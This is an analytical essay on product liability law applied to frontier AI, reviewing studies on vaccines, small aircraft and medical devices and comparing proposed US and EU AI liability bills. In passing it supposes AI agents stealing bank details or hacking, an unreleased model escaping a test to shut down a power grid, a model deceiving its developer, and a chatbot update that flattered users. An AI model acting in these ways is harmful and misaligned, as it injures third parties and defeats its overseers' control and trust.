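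Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that these studies examine the shift from negligence to liability for defects, so they cannot show how safe products would be if injured customers had no right to sue at all. Goldberg and Zipursky also consider aircraft and vaccines unusual, because a plane has to stay in the air to be any use and a vaccine maker has few alternative designs. They add that news coverage and regulation might work less well without lawsuits, since all three reinforce one another. They cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms indicated that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear idea of what to change.

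Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, say they do not want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They also argue that if negligence law had made firms careful, the stricter rules should have made them more careful and reduced accidents. This doesn't follow, because a firm that already takes every precaution worth its cost has no reason to add more when it faces more lawsuits. It might still drop some of those precautions if nobody could sue. The studies are decent evidence that expanding liability did little for safety in these industries, but poor evidence about the effects of abolishing it.

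### The vaccine compensation scheme

Parents who sued over the DPT vaccine claimed that its whooping-cough component had caused brain damage. An article published by the Cato Institute describes a $1.3 million verdict in 1984 based on the argument that the country should have been using a different vaccine, which Eli Lilly had made and then abandoned. Wyeth stopped selling DPT that year and Connaught withdrew for a time, leaving Lederle as the main supplier. Federal health officials asked doctors to postpone booster doses. The price of a dose rose from less than 20 cents at the start of the decade to more than $11 in 1986.

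Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since October 1988, families have had to apply first to a federal compensation scheme funded by a tax on each dose. They do not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the scheme presumes causation for listed injuries that appear within a set time. They can reject its decision and sue, but not over side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine should have had a safer design. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that this would leave nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

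The scheme helped to stabilise supply, since Lederle and Connaught both kept making the vaccine. Even so, the United States ran short of most recommended childhood vaccines in 2001 and 2002, partly because Wyeth had stopped making some of them.

Monitoring improved after the act, which required doctors to report certain reactions. The government opened a national reporting system in 1990. In 1999, reports to that system helped link a new rotavirus vaccine to bowel obstructions in infants, and officials suspended the vaccine's use less than a year after its approval. Safety monitoring can therefore improve while manufacturers' liability falls, at least when a statute requires the reports and an agency reads them.

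The scheme's effect on the incentive to improve vaccines is less clear. Japan had used a purer whooping-cough vaccine with fewer side effects since 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996. Hundreds of lawsuits had not brought it to market quickly. It arrived after manufacturers had gained protection from liability, but this timing does not prove that protection helped, because the vaccine also needed large trials, which the government helped to fund. Amy Finkelstein found that three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 act, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies worked by increasing demand, so her overall result does not isolate the effect of removing liability.

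The DPT suits are also a poor test of deterrence because the vaccine probably did not cause most of the brain damage, in which case changing the vaccine could not have prevented it. In 2006, geneticists found that 11 of 14 patients whose illness doctors had attributed to whooping-cough vaccination had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy.

### Liability alongside the FDA

*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, by Philipson, Sun and Goldman, uses the vaccine scheme to study what liability adds when a regulator already controls safety. They found that the scheme lowered prices without affecting vaccine safety. They argue that the FDA's requirements already bind manufacturers, so lawsuits raise prices without leading manufacturers to invest more in safety. The evidence comes from one unusual product, and serious vaccine injuries are so rare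 that a modest change in safety would be hard to detect.

Philipson and Eric Sun also estimated what consumers would gain if activities that the FDA regulates well were exempt from product liability. Their estimates range from $47.8 billion to $754.7 billion a year, depending on how much of a drug's marginal cost they attribute to liability. The upper figure is almost 16 times the lower one, which makes the range little use for setting policy. The argument also depends on the FDA regulating these activities well, but the e-mails in which Merck's researchers discussed the heart risks of Vioxx came to light only through lawsuits.

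### Small aircraft after 1994

American sales of new small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many of them over decades-old planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against manufacturers once a plane was 18 years old. According to AVweb's *GARA*, people can still sue over an older plane if the manufacturer knowingly concealed information from the aviation regulator or if the victim was not on board.

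*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the 18-year limit on manufacturers' liability to measure how liability affects aircraft owners and pilots. The end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident (Tabarrok, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Marginal Revolution, 2013). The manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so the fall probably came from owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

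This comparison cannot show whether manufacturers design planes less carefully when they expect later protection from liability. The act probably changed the incentive to design carefully very little, because at an interest rate of 10 per cent, a dollar that a manufacturer might have to pay in 18 years is worth about 18 cents when it designs the plane.

The result should also apply to businesses that use AI agents, because a company that expects the developer to pay for every accident has less reason to limit an agent's permissions or keep backups. It doesn't apply to a stranger whose bank details the agent steals, because he had no control over the agent.

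### Research spending and patents

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms with higher liability costs, measured by their spending on liability insurance, generally did more research. At their average level, these costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, for example from 4 per cent of sales to 4.6 per cent. Very high liability costs reduced research spending.

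A moderate threat of lawsuits may well lead firms to look for safer designs, while a severe one makes new products unprofitable. But the study compares different firms at about the same time, so the causation could run the other way, since insurers may charge inventive firms more because nobody knows how their new products will behave. Research spending also includes work unrelated to safety.

A later study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo also found that less liability can mean less innovation. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reports that there were 14 per cent fewer medical-device patents in states that had limited malpractice claims against doctors. Doctors who fear lawsuits may be willing to pay for devices that reduce the risk of injury, and inventors respond to that demand. Patents are an imperfect measure of this response, since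 many never lead to a product.

Very high liability may have slowed the development of contraceptives in the United States. Viscusi cites a 1990 report in which the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the country had fallen a decade behind Europe, partly because of liability costs.

### When suppliers fear their customers' lawsuits

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to customers that it was changing its supply policy because of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. Other suppliers also withdrew. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, by Galasso and Luo, reproduces DuPont's letter in an appendix.

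*When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, an earlier draft by Galasso and Luo (2019), compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. They also fell relative to implant patents held by foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This makes a loss of patient confidence in implants a less likely explanation for the decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not design or make the implants from liability, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

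Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They do not subtract the injuries some of those devices would have caused, so the figure is not the net loss to society.

Large AI developers could likewise stop supplying small firms to avoid liability. Suppose a start-up pays a frontier developer $50,000 a year to run a counselling chatbot, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer will have to pay $20 million because the start-up cannot. The developer's expected loss is $200,000, four times its fee, so it cuts off the start-up, even if the chatbot does far more good than harm. DuPont's own patenting did not decline, so liability of this kind might do more to limit what other companies build with frontier models than to slow development of the models themselves.

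The case for holding an AI developer responsible is much stronger than the case for holding DuPont responsible. DuPont supplied a raw material and had no part in designing the implant, whereas the developer trains the behaviour that may injure the start-up's users.

### Device makers under litigation

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. They compared each firm's applications to sell new devices in a product category before, during and after mass litigation there. In years without litigation, a firm in an affected category had about a 37 per cent chance of filing at least one application. The chance fell to about 22 per cent during litigation, which lasted about seven years on average. Firms that sold similar devices but were not defendants also slowed their applications, though by less.

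The decline did not spread to other categories, and applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended. The firms' patenting did not fall, so they seem to have kept inventing but delayed new products. One reason may be that plaintiffs could use a redesigned device as evidence against the old one. Devices introduced during and after litigation were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries, which suggests that the lawsuits also made these firms more careful.

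Only 28 of the 2,089 product categories had any mass litigation, so these results rest on a small number of disputes. The study measures only the effect of actual lawsuits. Because all 45 firms faced the threat of being sued throughout, it cannot show how they would have behaved without that threat.

The paper's most useful finding for system cards is that public reports of device problems made litigation more likely, while hidden reports did not. The FDA normally publishes such reports, but between 1999 and 2019 it let some manufacturers submit summaries that it kept out of the public database. These summaries covered 5.8 million events.

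This is good evidence that publishing reports of harm invites lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to prefer confidential reporting. It does not show that fear of lawsuits made firms report less. The FDA created the hidden system to save its staff time, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that firms used it because it was efficient.

### Applying the results to frontier AI

None of these studies measures staged release or how candidly companies describe their products' risks. The fall in device applications shows only that firms delayed new products. The work on hidden reports comes closest to the second question, but it measures how disclosure affects litigation rather than the reverse.

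Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for frontier AI than for drugs or aircraft because no American agency has to approve a model before its release. The vaccine results depend even more on the FDA. Developers do face market pressure. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, long before any court could have ordered it to. But many users like being flattered, so the market can also reward a harmful design.

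Polinsky and Shavell, two of the leading sceptics of product liability, think the case for it is stronger when a product harms outsiders. Their reason is much the same as Weil's: a company does not lose customers by injuring strangers. They point out that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the Exxon Valdez oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next. Their reasoning is a good argument for making developers pay when their models injure people who never used them.

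Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which makes the effects of liability harder to measure and possibly more serious. A statistical study of so few firms could hardly separate the effect of a lawsuit from everything else that affected a company that year. Hospitals, for example, might have few alternatives if one developer stopped serving them, as doctors did when DPT vaccine manufacturers withdrew from the market.

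AI companies also release new versions much faster than device makers do. A seven-year pause would outlast several generations of models, and a developer that stopped releasing them would lose its customers to rivals. A developer seems more likely to keep releasing models during litigation and to change the features that plaintiffs complain about.

Some recent decisions fit that prediction. Character.AI announced in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued the company, that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. But federal regulators opened an inquiry into both companies in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the next month. As in Graham's case studies, liability may have sped up these changes without being necessary for them.

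A better test would compare a company's consumer chatbots with its coding tools, since most of the suits over injuries to users concern conversations with chatbots. Researchers could check whether developers began to test new chatbot features on small groups for longer after August 2025, when the Raines sued, and whether they did the same for coding tools. They could also compare what system cards report about each. If testing and disclosure changed only for chatbots, that would be some evidence that liability was the cause, though regulators and the press were also paying more attention to chatbots.

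## Proposals to widen developers' liability or trade protection for disclosure

Legislators are drafting AI liability rules without waiting for such studies. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define how careful developers have to be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model.

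Some proposals would make developers liable in more cases, and others would protect developers that publish information about their models. Each proposal has to specify what makes a developer liable and what excuses it from liability. Those choices largely determine whether a developer gains by releasing a model in stages or disclosing what it knows.

### A federal claim for defective AI

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim covering all AI systems, including frontier models. Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, careless warnings, breaking an express promise about the system, or distributing it in an unreasonably dangerous "defective condition". On the last ground, the developer would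 be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

A plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk to prove careless design. The bill does not clearly apply that requirement to the strict liability claim, and it does not define a defective condition. Plaintiffs would therefore plead strict liability whenever they could, and courts would have to decide whether it was easier to prove than careless design.

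The bill's definition of "design" includes testing, auditing, and the system's unexpected skills or behaviours. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a developer designed a system carelessly because it skipped a test, conduct that is hard to challenge under ordinary product law. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, so a fraud victim could sue without having suffered physical harm.

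For a warning claim, the victim would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given scientific knowledge when the product left the developer's control. How that date would be set for a hosted model is unclear, because the model stays under the developer's control. Compliance with safety regulations would count in the developer's favour but would not decide the case. A staged release would not explicitly count in the developer's favour.

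The rule on promises could change how developers write system cards. It covers any material, positive statement of fact about a system, so a perfect score on a self-harm test might count as a promise that the model handles conversations about self-harm safely. A developer would have good reason to publish the test's limitations with the score, or to leave the score out.

If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business that deployed its system would be liable instead. A start-up using a foreign open-weight model might have to pay for flaws it did not create. Businesses would then have a reason to choose models whose developers can pay, which would give those developers a commercial advantage.

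### Agents that hack

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of such agents civilly and criminally liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

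*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US Senate bill that would make a developer liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison. Before the bill appeared, Hawley had described it as covering "reckless" design, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). "Should have known" is closer to negligence, a low threshold for a crime, than to recklessness.

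Frontier developers routinely test how well their models hack and publish the results, so a system card would often be enough to prove that the developer knew what its model could do. Skipping the tests would not protect a developer much, because it should have known anyway. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Giving a model to vetted defenders first would be good evidence of reasonable safeguards. Releasing a strong hacking model as open weights would be much harder to defend, since users can remove its safeguards. The threat of prison might also lead executives to bring in lawyers before anyone wrote down what went wrong, as companies already do after data breaches.

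On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. A week earlier, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had urged senators to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

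Victims should win more often if they no longer have to prove carelessness. For injuries to strangers, the CLAIM Act could raise the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for above 40 per cent, the point at which staged release became worthwhile in the earlier example. But publishing evidence of its care would not free a developer from liability, and its records could still help victims prove causation. The Act's effect also depends heavily on whether the final text includes a development-risks defence.

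### Testing and records as evidence of a defect

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, has published two model bills for American states. They have no legal force unless a state enacts them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify a frontier model as a product even if its developer provides it as a service. Harmful outputs would count as part of the product, even if no one foresaw them. That would remove the distinction in *Garcia* between flaws in an app and the words its characters produce, although a developer could still argue that the Constitution protects those words as speech.

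One proposal would bring staged release into product law more directly than the others. Courts would keep the usual tests for defects but also consider whether people could realistically oversee and stop the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security procedures, and whether it had tested the model properly before release. The procedures include access controls for partners, monitoring after release and documentation of known limitations. Proper testing would include retesting whenever the developer changes how it deploys the model. If a developer expanded access from 50 vetted partners to the general public without retesting, a plaintiff could cite that as evidence of a defect.

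Developers would have to keep records for at least six years, including logs, test results and decisions to release a model despite identified risks. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference on the issues they concerned. The testing factor would also count against a developer that had never run the tests. The bill therefore increases the legal risk of skipping tests or failing to keep records, although engineers could still discuss their most serious concerns by telephone and record only the scores.

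A developer could not escape liability merely by complying with regulations or following the state of the art. It could avoid liability by proving that another person's substantial alteration of the model caused the harm, unless it should have known that the release would enable that alteration. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore usually remain liable after someone removed the model's safety training.

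Businesses that distribute or deploy a defective model could also be liable for the whole harm if their own conduct was a proximate cause. They could then seek contribution from the developer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility is hard to divide when a business builds an agent on an open model that another company hosts. Making each business liable for the whole harm means the victim doesn't have to divide it, but could discourage small firms from hosting open models.

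### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It exempts universities, users and independent businesses that deploy the models.

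Liability under the bill doesn't require a sale. If an unreleased model escaped during a test and shut down a power grid, the developer would be liable, whereas ordinary American product liability law probably would not apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories control the evidence. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

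The threshold also counts deaths that occur separately. If courts attributed 100 suicides in a year to one company's chatbots, the company could be strictly liable for all of them. But each family would have to prove that the chatbots also caused the other 99 deaths, which would be very difficult unless the cases were heard together. The threshold gives a developer some reason to release a model to a few partners first, because a small release is less likely to kill 100 people.

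A special clause in the bill would make open-weight developers strictly liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from modified versions. The bill's general rule has no foreseeability requirement or five-year limit, so if the clause replaces that rule, open-weight developers would be treated more leniently than developers that host their models. The institute probably did not intend this, because it presents the clause as placing responsibility on open releases. The clause also refers to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines.

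Even five years of liability might persuade a developer to host a powerful model rather than release its weights, which supporters of open weights would consider a loss. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that these models help defenders on balance.

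The bill does not require insurance, so it leaves largely unsolved the problem of developers that lack the assets to pay damages. It also leaves other injury claims in place, so candid documents could still expose a developer to punitive damages.

### Immunity for developers that publish

In June 2025 the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other learned professionals use AI to serve clients. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a developer would be immune from civil liability for the AI's errors if it published documents describing the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses, and kept them up to date. It would lose the immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

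The best argument for this exchange is that a professional can act on the information. If a radiologist knows that a model often misses small fractures, she can check those scans herself. But a developer has to publish only the limitations it knows about, so one that runs few tests has less to disclose and keeps its immunity unless a court finds it reckless. If the radiologist was careful, the patient might recover nothing, even if the developer was careless. The bill also does not reward staged release.

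Illinois SB 3444, a bill introduced in 2026, goes much further. It would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, while it was before the state Senate. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency should come with accountability.

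SB 3444 and the ARCH Act set almost the same thresholds, but above them SB 3444 gives developers immunity, while the ARCH Act makes them strictly liable. Under SB 3444, a careless developer could perversely owe damages for killing 99 people but nothing for killing 100. The bill's supporters could reply that liability does little to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway, so society may as well trade liability for information. This argument is reasonable for a small company but much less convincing for one that could pay tens of billions of dollars.

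In December 2025, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, proposed that the law punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development largely alone, with Congress overriding state rules on development. Developers would publish basic facts about each model, such as who built it, when its training data ends and what it is for. Customers would find these facts useful but would learn little about dangerous capabilities, because the proposal does not require developers to publish safety tests.

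The table compares the proposals. "Staging" and "disclosure" refer to the incentives they would probably create.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main excuse | Staging | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warning, broken promise, or dangerous defect | Unforeseeable risk, for warning claims | Slightly encouraged | Fuller warnings, fewer unqualified claims |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by an agent without reasonable safeguards | Reasonable safeguards | Encouraged for hacking models | Ignorance protects little, but prosecution could discourage candour |
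| CLAIM Act draft | Harm by an AI agent | Reasonable care is no excuse | Encouraged if victims can prove causation | Mixed |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Defect, judged partly by testing and controls | Another person's unforeseeable alteration | Encouraged, especially testing between stages | Encouraged through records |
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm | Almost none | Encouraged, especially for hosted models | Little direct effect |
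| RISE Act | Recklessness or missing documents | Published limitations, in professional use | Little effect | Encouraged for known flaws only |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intentional or reckless catastrophe, or missing reports | Published reports | Weakened | Encouraged, but reports may say little |
| a16z roadmap | Mainly harmful use | Model development mostly exempt | Weakened | Basic facts only |

### What a safe harbour rewards

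Laws such as the RISE Act and SB 3444 create safe harbours, which shield a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions. Their effect depends heavily on those conditions. In the earlier example, a model had a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, which a $1 million study would reveal and a $15 million repair would partly fix. Without a safe harbour, the developer expected to pay $4 million if it skipped the study, and $8.5 million if it studied and repaired the model and jurors punished it for what it knew.

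Suppose a safe harbour removes all liability, and it costs a developer $200,000 to produce a report listing the tests it has already run. The table shows the cheapest way to qualify under different conditions, assuming customers do not react to what the developer publishes.

| Condition for immunity | What the developer does | Developer's expected cost | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
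| Publish a report on existing tests | Publishes the report, skips the study | $0.2m | $20.2m |
| Run the study and publish the result | Runs the study, does not repair | $1m | $21m |
| Run the study, publish the result and repair any flaw | Runs the study and repairs any flaw | $2.5m | $7.5m |

If immunity depends only on filing a report, a developer can get it without doing a real study. If it depends on a real study, society gets the information, but the developer loses its legal reason to act on it. Only the last condition in the table makes the model safer. However, publishing a serious flaw might lead customers or journalists to demand a repair, so requiring a study may work better than the table suggests.

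A safe harbour can also stop the standard of care from rising as safety tests improve. Suppose researchers develop a test next year that costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. Under negligence law, a court could find a developer careless for not using it, but a safe harbour based on an older list of tests would still protect that developer. Legislators could make the protection expire or let an agency update the list, but agencies are often slow and AI changes quickly.

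MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states offer safe harbours to companies that follow risk-management practices such as the NIST AI framework. This resembles Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law, which gives businesses a defence to some data-breach claims if they follow a recognised security standard. Risk-management frameworks are flexible enough to last, but a company can follow one on paper without making a particular model safe. Texas's 2025 AI act protects companies from state enforcement if they discover a violation through their own testing. This rewards companies for looking for violations, but it does not protect them from suits by injured people.

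A smaller reward may be better. Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law protects companies that follow recognised standards from punitive damages but does not reduce victims' compensation. In the AI example, removing punitive damages alone was not enough to make the study worthwhile. Legislators could make it worthwhile by combining this protection with the adverse inference in the Future of Life Institute's product bill, which would help victims of untested models win more often. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on combining approaches to liability.

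### Disclosure that is already compulsory

The largest developers must already disclose much of the information that safe harbours would reward them for disclosing. If a developer has to publish a safety report anyway, the public gains little by granting immunity in exchange for it.

California's transparency act, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators. They must publish this report even for a limited commercial release, such as giving the model to partners for their own use, but not when they share the model mainly for evaluation.

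Large developers must also regularly send summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use to the state, so the act covers models before release. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the act defines these incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in by an escaped AI agent that injures nobody may not count unless the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

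New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice also give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report before release. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But much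 of this disclosure is confidential, so regulators learn more from it than victims do.

The Trump administration has tried to extend incident reporting without a statute. Eastland reports that on 9 October 2026 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The task force did not specify the consequences of failing to disclose. A company cannot easily tell from such a statement which incidents it must report, or whether a report might be used against it.

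### Whether a breach helps the victim

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and victims cannot sue for a missing report alone, but they may be able to use the violation in a negligence case. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect.

That presumption would seldom help the family of one chatbot user, because SB 53 is concerned with incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The family would also struggle to prove that publishing a report on time would have prevented the harm. A plaintiff would have a better case if the developer had failed to follow its own safety framework. For example, if the framework required outside testing before a public release and the developer skipped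 it, the framework would be strong evidence that the developer itself thought the testing necessary. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

The AI LEAD Act would go further by treating a product that violates a safety statute as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. Filing a report late would probably not make a model defective under this provision, because it breaks a rule about the developer's conduct without making the model itself unsafe.

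Under the EU's product liability directive, a court could similarly presume a defect if a developer ignored the EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. Failing to file a document seems too remote from the injury to trigger the presumption, and breaking the voluntary code would not trigger it by itself.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to give victims more help with claims that depend on fault, including some that the product directive excludes, such as claims by companies and discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. Critics thought it overlapped with the AI Act and the new product directive. Its defenders feared that different national rules would take its place.

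The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. If an AI agent wrecks a company's servers, the company therefore has to rely on national law. Where that law offers little access to evidence, the court may never see the developer's confidential safety reports.

### A single federal rule

Developers complain that they cannot comply with fifty sets of state rules. Congress could preempt state regulations while leaving injury claims alone. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) sets out a draft bill along these lines, which combines transparency duties, reliance on judge-made common law, and a three-year "national learning period" intended to prevent a patchwork of state regulation.

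In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to pass.

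The wording of a bill's preemption clause can matter more to victims than the safety duties the bill creates. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also barred many injury suits, because a jury's award can impose a requirement much as a regulation does. A bill aimed at state regulators could therefore also bar injury suits unless it includes a clause preserving them. The AI LEAD Act avoids this by overriding only state laws that conflict with it and allowing states to provide stronger protection.

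The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) finds that the draft would preempt some state AI rules but might leave substantial room for general consumer-protection laws.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill in September 2026. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block some releases, let developers challenge those decisions in court, and override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government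 should have and who should run the safety tests.

This would affect staging more directly than liability does. A developer could use results from a small release to persuade the government to allow a wider one, as drug companies do with results from clinical trials. It would also have to disclose information to the government, even if it feared lawsuits. But if victims could not sue for a breach of the federal duty and the bill preempted their state claims, they would depend on an agency to discover careless releases. The Vioxx and ignition-switch cases are good reasons not to rely only on an agency.

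Any of these federal bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Durbin and Lummis are retiring, so the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will need new lead sponsors. The party that controls each chamber of the new Congress will largely decide which bills get hearings. Roll Call reports that at the September hearing, Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards and reviews, while most Republicans stressed competition with China. Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. A compromise that gives developers preemption in exchange for audits and a duty of care therefore seems more likely to pass than strict liability alone.
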